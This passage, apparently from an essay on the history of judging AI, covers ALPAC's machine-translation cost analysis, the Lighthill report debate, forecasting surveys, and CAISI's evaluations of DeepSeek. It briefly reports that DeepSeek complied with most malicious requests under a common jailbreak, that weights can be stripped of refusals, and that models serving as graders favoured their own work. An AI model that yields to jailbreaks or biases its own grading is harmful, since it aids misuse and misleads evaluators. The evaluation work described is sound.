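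The Air Force reported that its translation system saved money over using its own staff, while ALPAC called the same system a waste of money because JPRS would have charged less for better and quicker work. Both claims could be true because they compared the system with different alternatives. The prices came from a study of the Air Force's operation by the consulting firm Arthur D. Little. Josselson describes a 1965 evaluation, apparently the same one, which found the costs of human and machine-aided translation competitive and called the system "technically and economically feasible".

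JPRS was the right comparator in one important respect, because the Air Force could have used it. By the committee's account, JPRS could have doubled its output at once. The committee chose JPRS because it was relatively cheap and its costs were known and stable, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Cost Estimates of Various Types of Translation*. However, JPRS charged one price for everything, and only about 35% of its 1964 output was scientific or technical. The rest included newspaper articles, for which it paid translators much less than for Chinese. The flat price may therefore have understated the cost of translating a Russian physics paper.

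The evidence that JPRS did better work is weaker than the evidence on price. Seven editors ranked ten documents, and the five from JPRS averaged 470 points out of a possible 700, against 355 for the four edited machine translations. But the documents covered different subjects, including lasers and farming, so the rankings may partly reflect how well the Russian originals were written. The lowest-ranked document was a rough draft by a human translator at the Air Force.

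The committee's preferred alternative, human translators with computer-made glossaries, would also have cost more than JPRS. For an agency that needed 11 million Russian words a year, the committee estimated $400,000 for edited machine translation, $310,000 for translators with glossaries and $240,000 for JPRS. It rated the glossary method "excellent" and JPRS only "fair", so the extra money might have been well spent. But the committee reached $310,000 by assuming that glossaries would save half of a translator's time, and the Mannheim trial had found about 40%. With that figure, the estimate rises to about $340,000, close to the $350,000 for outside contractors.

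Raw output was far cheaper to produce, at $7.63 per 1,000 Russian words, but it cost the reader time. The committee expressed the net saving as

S = C_H − C_M − W × N × (T_M − T_H),

where C_H and C_M are the costs of human and machine translation, W is the reader's hourly cost, N the number of readers, and T_M and T_H the hours they need for the machine and human versions. The saving before anyone reads the text is 21.60 − 7.63 = $13.97. A reader cost $10 an hour and took 0.08 hours for 1,000 words of good English, or 0.16 hours for raw output if Carroll's ratio held. Each reader therefore used up 80 cents of the saving, and it was gone by the eighteenth.

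This result rests on mismatched units, because the committee converted the JPRS price to Russian words but left the reading times in English words. With the units corrected, each reader loses $1.08, and raw output breaks even at about 13 readers. If raw output takes only 27% longer to read, as it did for Orr and Small's physicists, the loss falls to about 29 cents per reader and the break-even point rises to about 47 readers.

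At one agency, about 90% of documents went out in 175 copies, and the committee counted every copy as a reader. If 175 people did read each document in full, human translation was better value on any of these assumptions. But the committee suspected that agencies produced translations nobody read, and it recommended a study of this. If most copies went unread, raw machine output might have been better value.

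The Air Force's machine system also compared badly on speed. The average document took 109 days to pass through it, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *The Crucial Problems of Translation*, while JPRS guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days. Very little of the delay came from the computer, which translated about 7,600 words an hour and so needed little more than an hour for an average document of 8,000 words. Queues, editing and production took up the rest. Oak Ridge, which skipped the editing, delivered in a week. The committee had measured the Air Force's whole operation, which was the right measure for a decision about that operation but a poor basis for judging how fast machine translation could be.

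### The sentences of 1954

The report also contrasts machine translations from two dates. The older ones come from a public demonstration by Georgetown University and IBM in New York on 7 January 1954. According to Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, the system had 250 dictionary entries and six grammar rules, and it translated more than 60 prepared Russian sentences. One rule reversed two words when their dictionary codes required it, so that the Russian for "general major" came out as "major general". Most of the sentences were short statements about chemistry that used a few verbs such as "prepare", "obtain" and "determine".

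Newspapers put the event on their front pages. Leon Dostert, the Georgetown linguist behind it, forecast that computers might be able to convert meaning between languages in important areas in "five, perhaps three, years". He also thought 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. The demonstration had used one rule for about every 42 entries, so he expected each rule to cover nearly five times as many entries, in a language with far more exceptions.

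ALPAC printed eleven sentences from the 1954 demonstration, such as "TNT is produced from coal", after passages from an article on space biology translated by four newer systems. One of these systems listed "onion/bow" among the seeds of higher plants, because the Russian word can mean either. The committee correctly remarked that the earlier samples were more readable, but Hutchins calls the comparison a major flaw. The 1954 system had to translate only sentences that its builders had chosen, whereas the newer ones were general-purpose programs translating a text for which nobody had prepared their dictionaries. Two of the four were also still experimental prototypes, which the committee did not mention.

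The committee did describe the older sentences as "simple, or selected, text" and called such results deceptively encouraging. The contrast is a fair and useful warning about demonstrations, but it doesn't show how much the systems improved between 1954 and 1965, because the text changed along with the machine. To measure progress, the committee could have given the 1954 sentences to the newer systems, or the space biology article to the old one, whose dictionary would have lacked most of the words. Either test would probably have shown an improvement, though perhaps a small one for the money spent.

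### Hutchins's wider objections

Hutchins also objects that the committee considered only translation from Russian into English for American government users, ignoring commerce and industry. The narrow scope was arguably reasonable, because three federal agencies had asked for advice about their own needs, and a narrow question is easier to answer well. But the committee's conclusion was broader than its evidence. It wrote that there was no useful machine translation and no predictable prospect of any, without limiting the claim to American officials who read Russian science. It knew of at least one customer with different needs. The European Coal and Steel Community, whose computerised glossaries it praised, had to translate among French, German, Italian and Dutch, so the surplus of Russian translators in Washington did not help it.

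Hutchins also disputes the report's most quoted number, the roughly $20 million that the committee said the government had spent on machine translation and related subjects in ten years. He finds that this includes conferences, ALPAC's own costs, linguistic research with other aims and probably a good deal of computer equipment. He puts the true figure for American research on machine translation at perhaps $12 to $13 million.

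Josselson records that other critics complained that the committee had judged machine output from 1964 and ignored later improvements. The samples were less than a year old when the committee submitted its report in August 1965, and about two years old when the report became public in November 1966. But the gap in Carroll's ratings was large, so anyone who argues that newer output would have changed the verdict needs to show how much better it was. Hutchins himself agrees that the quality was poor and that the results didn't appear to justify the money.

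### Programmers with and without AI

The closest modern equivalent of the postediting experiment is a trial by METR. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked for years on large software projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected it to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

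The comparison was demanding because these programmers knew their own code extremely well. Like ALPAC's fastest translators, they had the least to gain from a machine's draft and spent time correcting it. A newcomer to the same project might have benefited, and the tools of early 2025 are long out of date. The finding about method is more durable, since a survey of the same programmers would have reported that the tools saved time, although measurement showed that the work took longer.

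METR began a second trial later in 2025, but some programmers refused to join a study that might make them work without AI, and others held back the tasks for which they most wanted it. *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports that programmers from the first trial now appeared to take 18% less time with AI, with a range of uncertainty from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Because of the missing programmers and tasks, METR thinks the real gains were probably larger. ALPAC did not have this problem, since nearly all translators still worked without a machine. An evaluator who waits until a tool is popular may find few people willing to work without it for comparison.

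### Novices in the laboratory

The choice of comparator matters even more in tests of uplift in biology, where it is usually novices with ordinary internet access. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks related to virology with or without AI models. About 5% of those with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with nearly 7% of those with the internet alone.

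This apparent null result rests on only about four successes in one group and five in the other. A trial of this size would detect a true doubling of the success rate less than a third of the time. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore makes a very large uplift from the models of mid-2025 unlikely, but it is consistent with a moderate uplift or none.

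A second trial had a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer, and some of the problems took many hours. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of problems for which the researchers had expert scores.

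The two results are compatible, because a model can more easily give a novice a correct answer on a screen than manual skill. Zhang and colleagues also had a third comparator, the models working alone, which often did better than the novices using them. Testing only the novices would have underestimated what the models could do, while testing only the models would have overestimated how much of that ability novices could use.

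### Benchmark scores and real work

Orr and Small's students could answer three-quarters of their physics questions from text that no journal would have printed. The research group Epoch AI looked for a similar gap in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). It gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it sets for its employees. No model met that standard on any task.

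Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so a buyer who relied on the index would have seen no reason to prefer either. On the real tasks, however, Fable averaged 82% of the employee standard and Astra averaged 65%.

These percentages depend on one organisation's tasks and graders, and Epoch's standard is high. A different comparison gave a more favourable result, with two of the Claude models analysing a data centre about as well as a contractor would have. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so an evaluator who had used them as graders might well have reported that they met the standard.

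## Choosing the judges: the Lighthill report and its critics

Britain's Science Research Council got its best-known verdict on AI from one man, Sir James Lighthill, who had none of the timed trials, readers' ratings or price lists that ALPAC had to work from. Lighthill was an applied mathematician at Cambridge, famous for his work on fluid flow. He finished his survey in July 1972, and the council published it the next year with replies from four other scientists. The volume, the *Lighthill Report* by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), contains his verdict and some of the best arguments against it.

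### Thirty-nine days of work

Lighthill said he would describe how AI looked to "a lay person" after two months of reading, conversation and correspondence. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) reports that Lighthill's papers include an account of 39 whole days of work at £12.60 a day, or £491.40 in all. Lighthill ran no tests and listed no references. The published version of the report leaves out his specific comments on British projects, so readers could not check his general statements against particular cases.

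Lighthill named about fifty people whose writings, letters or conversation had helped him, but did not say who had supplied what. Donald Michie, who had founded the machine intelligence group at Edinburgh, complained in his published reply that Lighthill had only read the work of the leading Americans on the list and had not consulted them. Michie estimated that the United States was then putting at least twenty times as much effort into the subject as Britain.

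Michie gave two accounts of Lighthill's visit to Edinburgh. In 1973 he implied that Lighthill had never asked to see the robotics work. In *Lighthill 17 years on*, Michie (1990) wrote that Lighthill had asked to see the robot but had not wanted anyone to run it or its project leaders to explain it. Michie was not a neutral witness, because his project lost its funding, but in both accounts Lighthill never watched the robot work. A demonstration might have misled him, as the Georgetown demonstration misled reporters in 1954, but he could have guarded against that by choosing the robot's test objects himself.

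### The three categories

Lighthill divided AI research by motive. Category A, advanced automation, covers machines meant to replace people at particular tasks, such as reading handwriting, translating, packing containers or determining chemical structures. He judged this work as engineering, comparing its results and cost with those of conventional methods. Category C is the computer-based study of the central nervous system. He judged its programs, which model how brains and minds work, by how well they fitted data from neurobiology and psychology.

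The letter B stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". A robot in Lighthill's sense mimics some human abilities without replacing anyone in useful work. It didn't need a body, so he counted programs that played chess or discussed toy blocks. Michie objected that B really meant any experimental programming with no obvious use in A or C, which put computer chess in B and robot parcel-packing in A.

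However, Agar found that Michie, himself a researcher in the field, had drawn a very similar map in the 1960s, in a study for the same council. Michie's map showed computing and brain research as the two ends of a dumbbell, with a question mark on the bar between them.

Lighthill thought A and C had made respectable progress, though less than people had hoped. His case against B can be set out in five steps:

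1. Work in B has no aim of its own, so it deserves money only for what it gives to A and C.
2. After twenty-five years it has fallen far short of what its supporters promised.
3. Its programs succeed only when people supply detailed knowledge of a narrow subject, so the intelligence in them is human.
4. General programs that lack such knowledge meet a combinatorial explosion, an increase in the number of possibilities too fast for any computer.
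5. The one outstanding recent success does not change this picture.

Lighthill concluded that robot research, which was meant to be a bridge between automation and the study of the central nervous system, was failing. He expected AI to split over the next twenty-five years into parts that belonged with their neighbouring subjects.

### Whether AI had an aim of its own

Stuart Sutherland, a professor of experimental psychology at Sussex, proposed in his reply that the B in Lighthill's category B should stand for "basic" research. Its aim was to find out what mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour, regardless of whether any animal used them or whether they were the cheapest way to do a job. Michie compared robots to wind tunnels, arguing that aircraft design and the study of birds are linked by aerodynamics, not by the building of wind tunnels.

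John McCarthy of Stanford, one of the founders of AI research, made the same objection most fully. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, he argued that some features of a problem do not depend on who is solving it. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. Lighthill's categories had no place for the study of such features.

This objection succeeds because Lighthill gave no reason to think that a general study of problem solving was worthless. He had no category for it, so any result had to count either as a contribution to another subject or as nothing.

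It was still fair to ask whether the general study had found anything. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who broadly agreed with Lighthill, doubted that there were many general principles to discover, but he named one in his comment, the Hart–Nilsson–Raphael theorem. It applies to searches for the shortest route through a network that are guided by an estimate of the remaining distance. If the estimate is never too high, the search is certain to find the shortest route, whether the network represents a road map or a puzzle. Michie listed several more methods of this general type. The field therefore had an aim and some results, though the replies did not settle how much public money they justified.

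### Failed forecasts and automatic landing

Lighthill had received letters from "able and respected scientists" who thought that an all-purpose intelligence might arrive in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He cited the failure of earlier predictions as a reason to doubt these new ones. Sutherland replied that wild forecasts had nothing to do with the merit of the work. He was right about the merit, but a council asked for money on the basis of new forecasts has good reason to look at how the old ones turned out.

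Lighthill also claimed that reports from the world's robotics centres were "all disenchanting", but the evidence for this is weaker. Sutherland thought that a visit to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), then the most important AI laboratory, would soon dispel that impression. If Michie is right about whom Lighthill consulted, Lighthill did not ask the laboratory's leaders.

Lighthill also held AI to the standard of the best conventional engineering. An automatic landing system built with ordinary control technology already outperformed human pilots, and the British authorities had certified it only once satisfied that it would fail less than once in ten million landings. McCarthy answered that the system had radio signals to guide it and a straight runway guaranteed to be clear. Landing on an unmarked dirt strip that might have cows or potholes, he said, would require AI. As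 with ALPAC's prices, both sides could be right because they had different alternatives in mind. An airline had no use for AI at a large airport in 1972, but the harder problem could still be worth studying.

### Whose intelligence was in the program

The best chess programs of the time played at the level of an experienced English county club player. Lighthill credited even this to the people who had written the formula for scoring each position, and argued that the computer supplied only speed and reliability.

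Lighthill assumed that a chess program's scoring formula mattered most, which anyone who worked on such programs would have known was wrong. According to McCarthy, early programmers had made the same assumption until experiments showed that a losing program had usually failed to examine the right line of play, and had seldom misjudged the position at the end of it.

But the mistake only slightly weakens Lighthill's premise, because people also wrote the rules about which lines to examine. Sutherland conceded that nobody could yet make a program create its own heuristics, the rules of thumb that shorten a search. Needham gave the example of looking for a letter from the Science Research Council in the file marked with the Council's name.

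Sutherland had a better objection, that it hardly matters where the knowledge comes from. Writing down what an expert knows in a form a program can use is difficult, and learning how to do it was one of the goals of basic AI. As Lighthill said, programs in 1972 did depend on human knowledge, but this was no reason to stop studying how to give it to them.

### How a search grows

Lighthill singled out the combinatorial explosion as a general cause of AI's disappointments. If there are n choices at each step, a search r steps deep has n^r possible paths. The table shows how this growth affects a program playing a game with 30 legal moves at every turn, roughly as many as in chess. It lists the number of lines of play when the program looks two, four, six or eight moves ahead, including the opponent's, and the time needed to examine them at 1,000 lines a second.

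| Moves ahead | All lines | Time for all lines | Lines with ideal pruning | Lines with only three moves considered per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900 | 0.9 seconds | 59 | 9 |
| 4 | 810,000 | 13.5 minutes | 1,799 | 81 |
| 6 | 729 million | 8.4 days | 53,999 | 729 |
| 8 | 656 billion | 21 years | 1.6 million | 6,561 |

A computer a thousand times faster would cut the 21 years to about a week. But in a fixed time it could search only about two moves further ahead, because each extra pair of moves multiplies the work by 900. This supports Lighthill's remark that the explosion rapidly cancels the benefit of more computing power.

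The last two columns show why his critics were less worried. Alpha-beta pruning, one of the methods on Michie's list, skips lines that cannot affect the choice of move. Suppose the program has found a move that keeps the game level, and then finds that the opponent has a winning answer to another move. It can drop that other move without examining the rest of the opponent's answers. The program still chooses as good a move as a full search would. If it happens to examine the best moves first, the number of lines for an even r falls from 30^r to

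2 × 30^(r/2) − 1.

The method cuts the time to look eight moves ahead from 21 years to 27 minutes. It works for any game in which one player's gain is the other's loss, so it is a general principle rather than a chess trick. But it only slows the explosion, because each further pair of moves still multiplies the work by about 30.

A program that considers only three promising moves at each turn can look eight moves ahead in less than seven seconds. But it may discard the winning move at the start, which was the type of failure McCarthy described.

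McCarthy complained that Lighthill treated the combinatorial explosion as a fairly recent discovery, when AI researchers had known about it from the beginning and had developed heuristics to deal with it. He admitted that some had briefly been too optimistic about proving theorems this way. Lighthill also doubted that even good heuristics could cope with a large body of knowledge. Sutherland called this doubt "almost an act of faith", and he was right that nobody could know in 1972. The arithmetic rules out blind search, but it doesn't show how much of the search a good heuristic will eliminate. Lighthill's argument therefore didn't justify calling the evidence on general-purpose programs "wholly discouraging", regardless of how his forecasts turned out.

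### Winograd's program and the question of credit

Lighthill had to explain the success of a doctoral thesis by Terry Winograd of MIT. Winograd had written a program that could hold a typed conversation in English about toy blocks on an imaginary table. It carried out commands to stack the blocks, answered questions about what it had done, and queried instructions that were ambiguous or impossible.

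Lighthill praised the thesis at length. He accepted that the program counted as a robot, but he thought its main contribution was to the study of human language, in category C. He also pointed out that a large computer and very sophisticated programming had been just enough for a slow conversation about a tabletop.

Sutherland objected that the program built on ten years of earlier work in B, including the programming languages Winograd used to write it. He suspected more generally that Lighthill was crediting C with the achievements of B. This is a serious problem with the categories, because basic research will always seem to have achieved little if its successes are credited to whichever subject finds them useful.

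But AI researchers also claimed too much credit. Sutherland had credited basic AI with the recent insight that a program cannot finish working out a sentence's grammar before it starts on the meaning. Needham had first met this idea sixteen years earlier, in work on computers and language, and it was not new then. He added that several of the programming techniques in Sutherland's defence had other origins, and concluded that by-products could not justify category B. McCarthy partly agreed. He thought most of the ideas that other fields had borrowed from AI could have come from elsewhere, though they had not.

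### The televised debate

In June 1973 Lighthill defended his views in a BBC television debate at the Royal Institution in London. *Lighthill Controversy Debate at the Royal Institution* (AIAI, University of Edinburgh, 2017) lists the other speakers as Michie, McCarthy and Richard Gregory, a psychologist who had worked at Edinburgh. A listing for the programme gives the proposition in its title, *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*.

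The proposition was a forecast about a machine, whereas the question in the report was whether a type of research was worth the council's support. Someone could agree that no general-purpose robot was in sight and still want to fund research on vision or language.

In his notes for the debate, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), McCarthy quoted a Soviet colleague's description of chess as the fruit fly of AI and asked whether Lighthill would advocate "doing genetics on elephants". The joke makes an argument for toy problems. Geneticists study fruit flies because they are cheap and breed quickly, and the flies' lack of practical use doesn't discredit genetics. McCarthy also responded to Lighthill's speculation that men build robots to make up for being unable to bear children, suggesting that it might be more fruitful to psychoanalyse the decision to have a fluid dynamicist judge AI.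 Sutherland had already pointed out that scientists' unconscious motives have no bearing on the value of their work.

McCarthy also planned to admit that the public had legitimate complaints. He thought too many researchers were satisfied to make a computer do something for the first time, without designing the experiment to teach them anything about how intelligence works. In his review he called this the "look ma, no hands" disease. Pierce had said much the same of speech research in 1969. This criticism seems more damaging to the AI of 1973 than most of Lighthill's, and more useful, because a council could have acted on it by asking applicants what they would learn if their program failed.

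### What outsiders and insiders miss

Michie thought choosing an outsider was a British habit. He wrote that the British establishment asks an expert in some other field for a view, while Americans ask an expert in a relevant one. He contrasted Lighthill with ALPAC, whose members knew enough about language and computing for researchers to trust that they had reached their verdict carefully.

Martin Lam, whose article had prompted Michie's, defended the British practice in a rejoinder printed after Sparck Jones's *Re Lam*. He argued that when public money is at stake and a field's own experts cannot settle the matter, the advice should not come from "the very insiders who are arguing their case". He had seen people evaluate funding they had shared in, and he thought it hard to find a judge who had never received any and did not hope to. He called Lighthill an "inside-outsider" because of his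 varied scientific background.

The council had both types of advice. In 1972 a panel of computing specialists reviewed much of the same ground and recommended special encouragement for machine intelligence, the opposite of what Lighthill's report implied. But Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked on machine models of the mind at Edinburgh, criticized the panel in his comment for grouping unrelated subjects together merely because none seemed to require the study of human thought.

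The researchers who replied to Lighthill also tended to favour their own kind of work. Michie and Sutherland, who came from the two main British centres of AI, both wanted the council to buy American computers for the field. Longuet-Higgins predicted that the most valuable work would be programs that express theories of human thought, which was his own subject. His printed comment only partly supports Lighthill, although Bushell places him firmly on Lighthill's side. He agreed that AI was mainly a tool for understanding the mind, but he sympathised with Sutherland's defence of basic research.

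Lighthill came from outside AI, but he had commitments of his own. Agar argues that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. That belief counted against category B before he looked at the evidence. Agar also found that the council had steered Lighthill early on, so he was not fully independent of it either.

Lighthill overlooked the field's own aims, got a technical detail of chess wrong, and mistook an old problem for a recent discovery. AI's defenders were slower to see which of their ideas came from outside the field and what else the money could have funded. Needham recognised the borrowed ideas because he knew computing well but did not depend on AI grants. McCarthy knew AI from the inside and had nothing to gain from a British grant. He did have £250 staked on a bet that chess programs would improve by 1978, but the bet at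 least tied his optimism to a deadline and a sum he could lose. People who know the subject well but do not depend on its funding seem to make the best judges. The council published Needham's comment only after Lighthill had reported and, if Michie is right, never asked McCarthy for one.

### Expectations of AI in 2026

The same divide appears in surveys today. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) compares the company's staff with the American public. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mostly over how fast it would improve. Lighthill and Sutherland also agreed on much of what the programs of 1972 could do.

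Staff at an AI company may know about unreleased models and see progress before anyone else. They may also own shares in the company, have chosen their jobs because they expected rapid progress, and spend their days with people who expect it too. The survey cannot show how much of their answers comes from what they know and how much from these other influences. Indifference does not seem to explain the public's lower figure, since 48% of Americans in an earlier survey by Anthropic (2026) put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 9 Public Opinion* (2026) finds wide gaps between AI experts in general and the public on jobs, the economy and healthcare.

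A third kind of judge is the superforecaster, someone with a strong record of predicting events in many fields. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a panel that includes superforecasters and AI experts. In April and May 2026 the institute asked them when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Both dates assume that AI reaches that level this century, and they would be later without that assumption.

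These dates do not contradict Anthropic's staff, because one great discovery by 2030 is a much lower bar than mastery of every desk job. They do show that expertise in AI does not by itself produce short timelines, since the experts' median date was the later of the two. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the same panel, found that most forecasts fell far short of the warnings from the heads of AI companies.

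On the panels' questions that have since been resolved, the forecasters have tended to be too cautious. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts in the field 8.6%, so knowledge of the subject helped only a little.

The 2025 panel gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The experts therefore expected this sooner than they expected AI to master professional work. That order is reasonable, because success on problems with checkable answers is weak evidence about jobs where the work is hard to check.

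The panel also gives a rough measure of how much the choice of judge matters. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. A government that consults one expert sees only that expert's uncertainty and cannot tell whether another would have given a very different answer.

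Panels also make mistakes. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a reader thanks the institute for revising its report after outsiders found an error in how it had presented a question about predicting other people's judgments. The institute had published enough detail for an outsider to catch the mistake, but Lighthill's readers had no such detail.

### The International AI Safety Report

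The nearest modern equivalent of Lighthill's survey is the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. Like Lighthill, they mostly reviewed existing research and did not run their own tests.

No single government chooses who assesses AI for the International AI Safety Report. More than 30 countries and international bodies, including the EU, the OECD and the United Nations, nominate members of an advisory panel, which comments on drafts. The chair and a team of independent writers decide what the text says. AISI provides the secretariat, so the UK government is closer to the work than the others. The report makes no policy recommendations. Lighthill did not cost any proposals, but he made clear which work he thought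 deserved support.

When contributors disagree, the report usually describes the range of opinion. On loss of control, for example, some experts find the danger implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention because the harm would be so great. The report treats a slowdown, steady progress and a sharp acceleration as plausible before 2030. This is more candid than a forced consensus, but "some experts" could mean three people or fifty. The Science Research Council did better on this point in 1973. It printed signed replies, so readers could see who disagreed with Lighthill and why.

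The interim edition of 2024 recorded one panel member's objection that its language might make the outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did. Others may doubt the neutrality of the chair, who signed a 2023 call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The second edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI's abilities and leaves out subjects that the first covered, such as privacy and environmental damage. The United States supported the first edition but, according to *TIME*, declined to back the second.

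Withdrawing support from a report does not identify an error in it, and a panel of 100 is harder to dismiss than one mathematician with a two-month commission. But readers cannot tell from the panel's size how many members hold each view. The writers could ask contributors for probabilities on the main disputed questions and publish the distribution of answers, as the Forecasting Research Institute does. They could also include signed dissents from contributors who want to explain their views.

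## Judging a rival country's AI

The Science Research Council could at least look for a judge with no stake in British AI. A government assessing a rival country's AI finds this harder because its own officials, companies and researchers all stand to gain or lose from the answer. Researchers can more easily ask for money if the rival is ahead, while ministers can more easily claim success if it is behind. In the early 1980s, Western governments had little to judge except a Japanese plan. State institutes can now download and test many Chinese models, but estimates of how far one of them trails the best American models range from two to eight months.

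### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year programme to build computers that would reason from stored knowledge as well as calculate. The planners called them the fifth generation of computers, following those built from valves, transistors, integrated circuits and very large-scale chips. A new institute in Tokyo, ICOT, ran the work with researchers on loan from the big electronics companies. The programme cost about ¥54 billion, roughly $400 million at 1992 exchange rates.

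Some goals of Japan's Fifth Generation project were easy to test. The planners measured speed in logical inferences, single steps such as concluding that Socrates is mortal because all men are. They wanted between 100 million and 1 billion a second, at least a thousand times what the machines of 1981 could do. Other goals were vaguer, such as a translation system with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy, with people doing the rest. If that meant translating 90% of words correctly, a 20-word sentence would be entirely right only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰).

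In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), the Stanford AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck presented Japan's plan to American readers as a bid to lead the world's computer industry. They urged the United States to respond with a national effort. Feigenbaum was well qualified to judge the plan, since he had pioneered expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as rules. But his field would also benefit if Americans became alarmed. There was no machine for a sceptic to test, so readers had to judge Japan's ambitions by how plausible they sounded.

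ICOT first built workstations for logic programming and later parallel computers, the largest with 512 processors, along with a language and an operating system to run them. The fastest reached roughly the lower end of the speed target. The project mostly dropped its broader goals in translation, speech and vision. In 1993, an American panel chaired by Feigenbaum reported on Japanese knowledge-based systems. It credited ICOT with real advances in parallel computing but saw little effect on what Japanese companies used. Ordinary workstations had meanwhile become fast and cheap enough that few customers needed a special machine for logic programming.

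### Alvey and Strategic Computing

Britain sent a delegation to the Tokyo conference where Japan's planners presented their goals in October 1981. A committee under John Alvey of British Telecom then proposed a national programme. It began in 1983 with a budget of £350 million over five years, £200 million of it public money. The programme covered chips, software engineering, human–computer interfaces, and "intelligent knowledge-based systems", a name that let the government fund AI again ten years after the Lighthill report.

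Guy, Georghiou and colleagues, who published the official evaluation in 1991, began work while the projects were still running. This let them interview participants before anyone knew how the projects would turn out. They saw no clear gain in the industry's competitiveness, but such a gain was probably out of the programme's reach from the start. The programme paid for research that companies could share, and competitiveness also depends on investment, management and sales.

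The US programme was larger and more specific. In its 1983 Strategic Computing plan, DARPA asked for $600 million for the first five years and promised three military demonstrations: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. In their history *Strategic Computing* (2002), Roland and Shiman put the spending at about $1 billion over ten years. They show that DARPA's managers had their own reasons for the programme and Japan was useful in selling it to Congress.

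By 1987 the vehicle could follow a road at about 20 km/h but could travel across country at only about 3 km/h, and DARPA soon ended that part of the programme. Roland and Shiman conclude that DARPA improved several components but never joined them into one intelligent machine. The useful results included Wayne's work on speech recognition.

Japan did not take the lead in computing, but that is almost no evidence of whether Alvey or Strategic Computing worked, because the Fifth Generation machines would very likely have found few buyers even if neither programme had existed. No one had an estimate of what American and British industry would have done without the money, which an evaluator would have needed to judge the programmes.

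### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025

Forty years later, anyone could download the rival's models from the internet. On 30 September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation that compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek lagged in "performance, cost, security and adoption". In the same announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

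The evidence on performance was the strongest. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity.

The other conclusions depended more on how CAISI had set up the comparison. It reported that one American model cost on average 35% less than V3.1 for similar performance. That figure is useful to a buyer, who can choose that model, but it does not show that American models in general were cheaper. DeepSeek was behind in adoption, but downloads of its models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

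On security, DeepSeek's most resistant model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals). This difference matters more to a company that offers the model to its customers than to a criminal who runs a private copy, because anyone who holds the weights can remove the refusals, as CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) later made clear. A closed American model also has protections outside the model, such as filters on what goes in and out, so a comparison of the two reflects both how well each model was trained and how its developer delivers it.

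CAISI's later work dealt with some of these problems. For its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026, CAISI (2026) committed to a set of benchmarks before seeing the results and published its rule for choosing an American model for the cost comparison. Only GPT-5.4 mini met the rule, and DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI has a duty to promote American technology, so its publication of a result that favoured DeepSeek makes its less favourable findings about DeepSeek easier to believe.

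### From scores to months

The V4 evaluation also put DeepSeek "about 8 months" behind the American frontier. To get from test scores to months, CAISI adapted a method that psychologists use to mark exams. It gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. CAISI puts the abilities on a scale where an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten.

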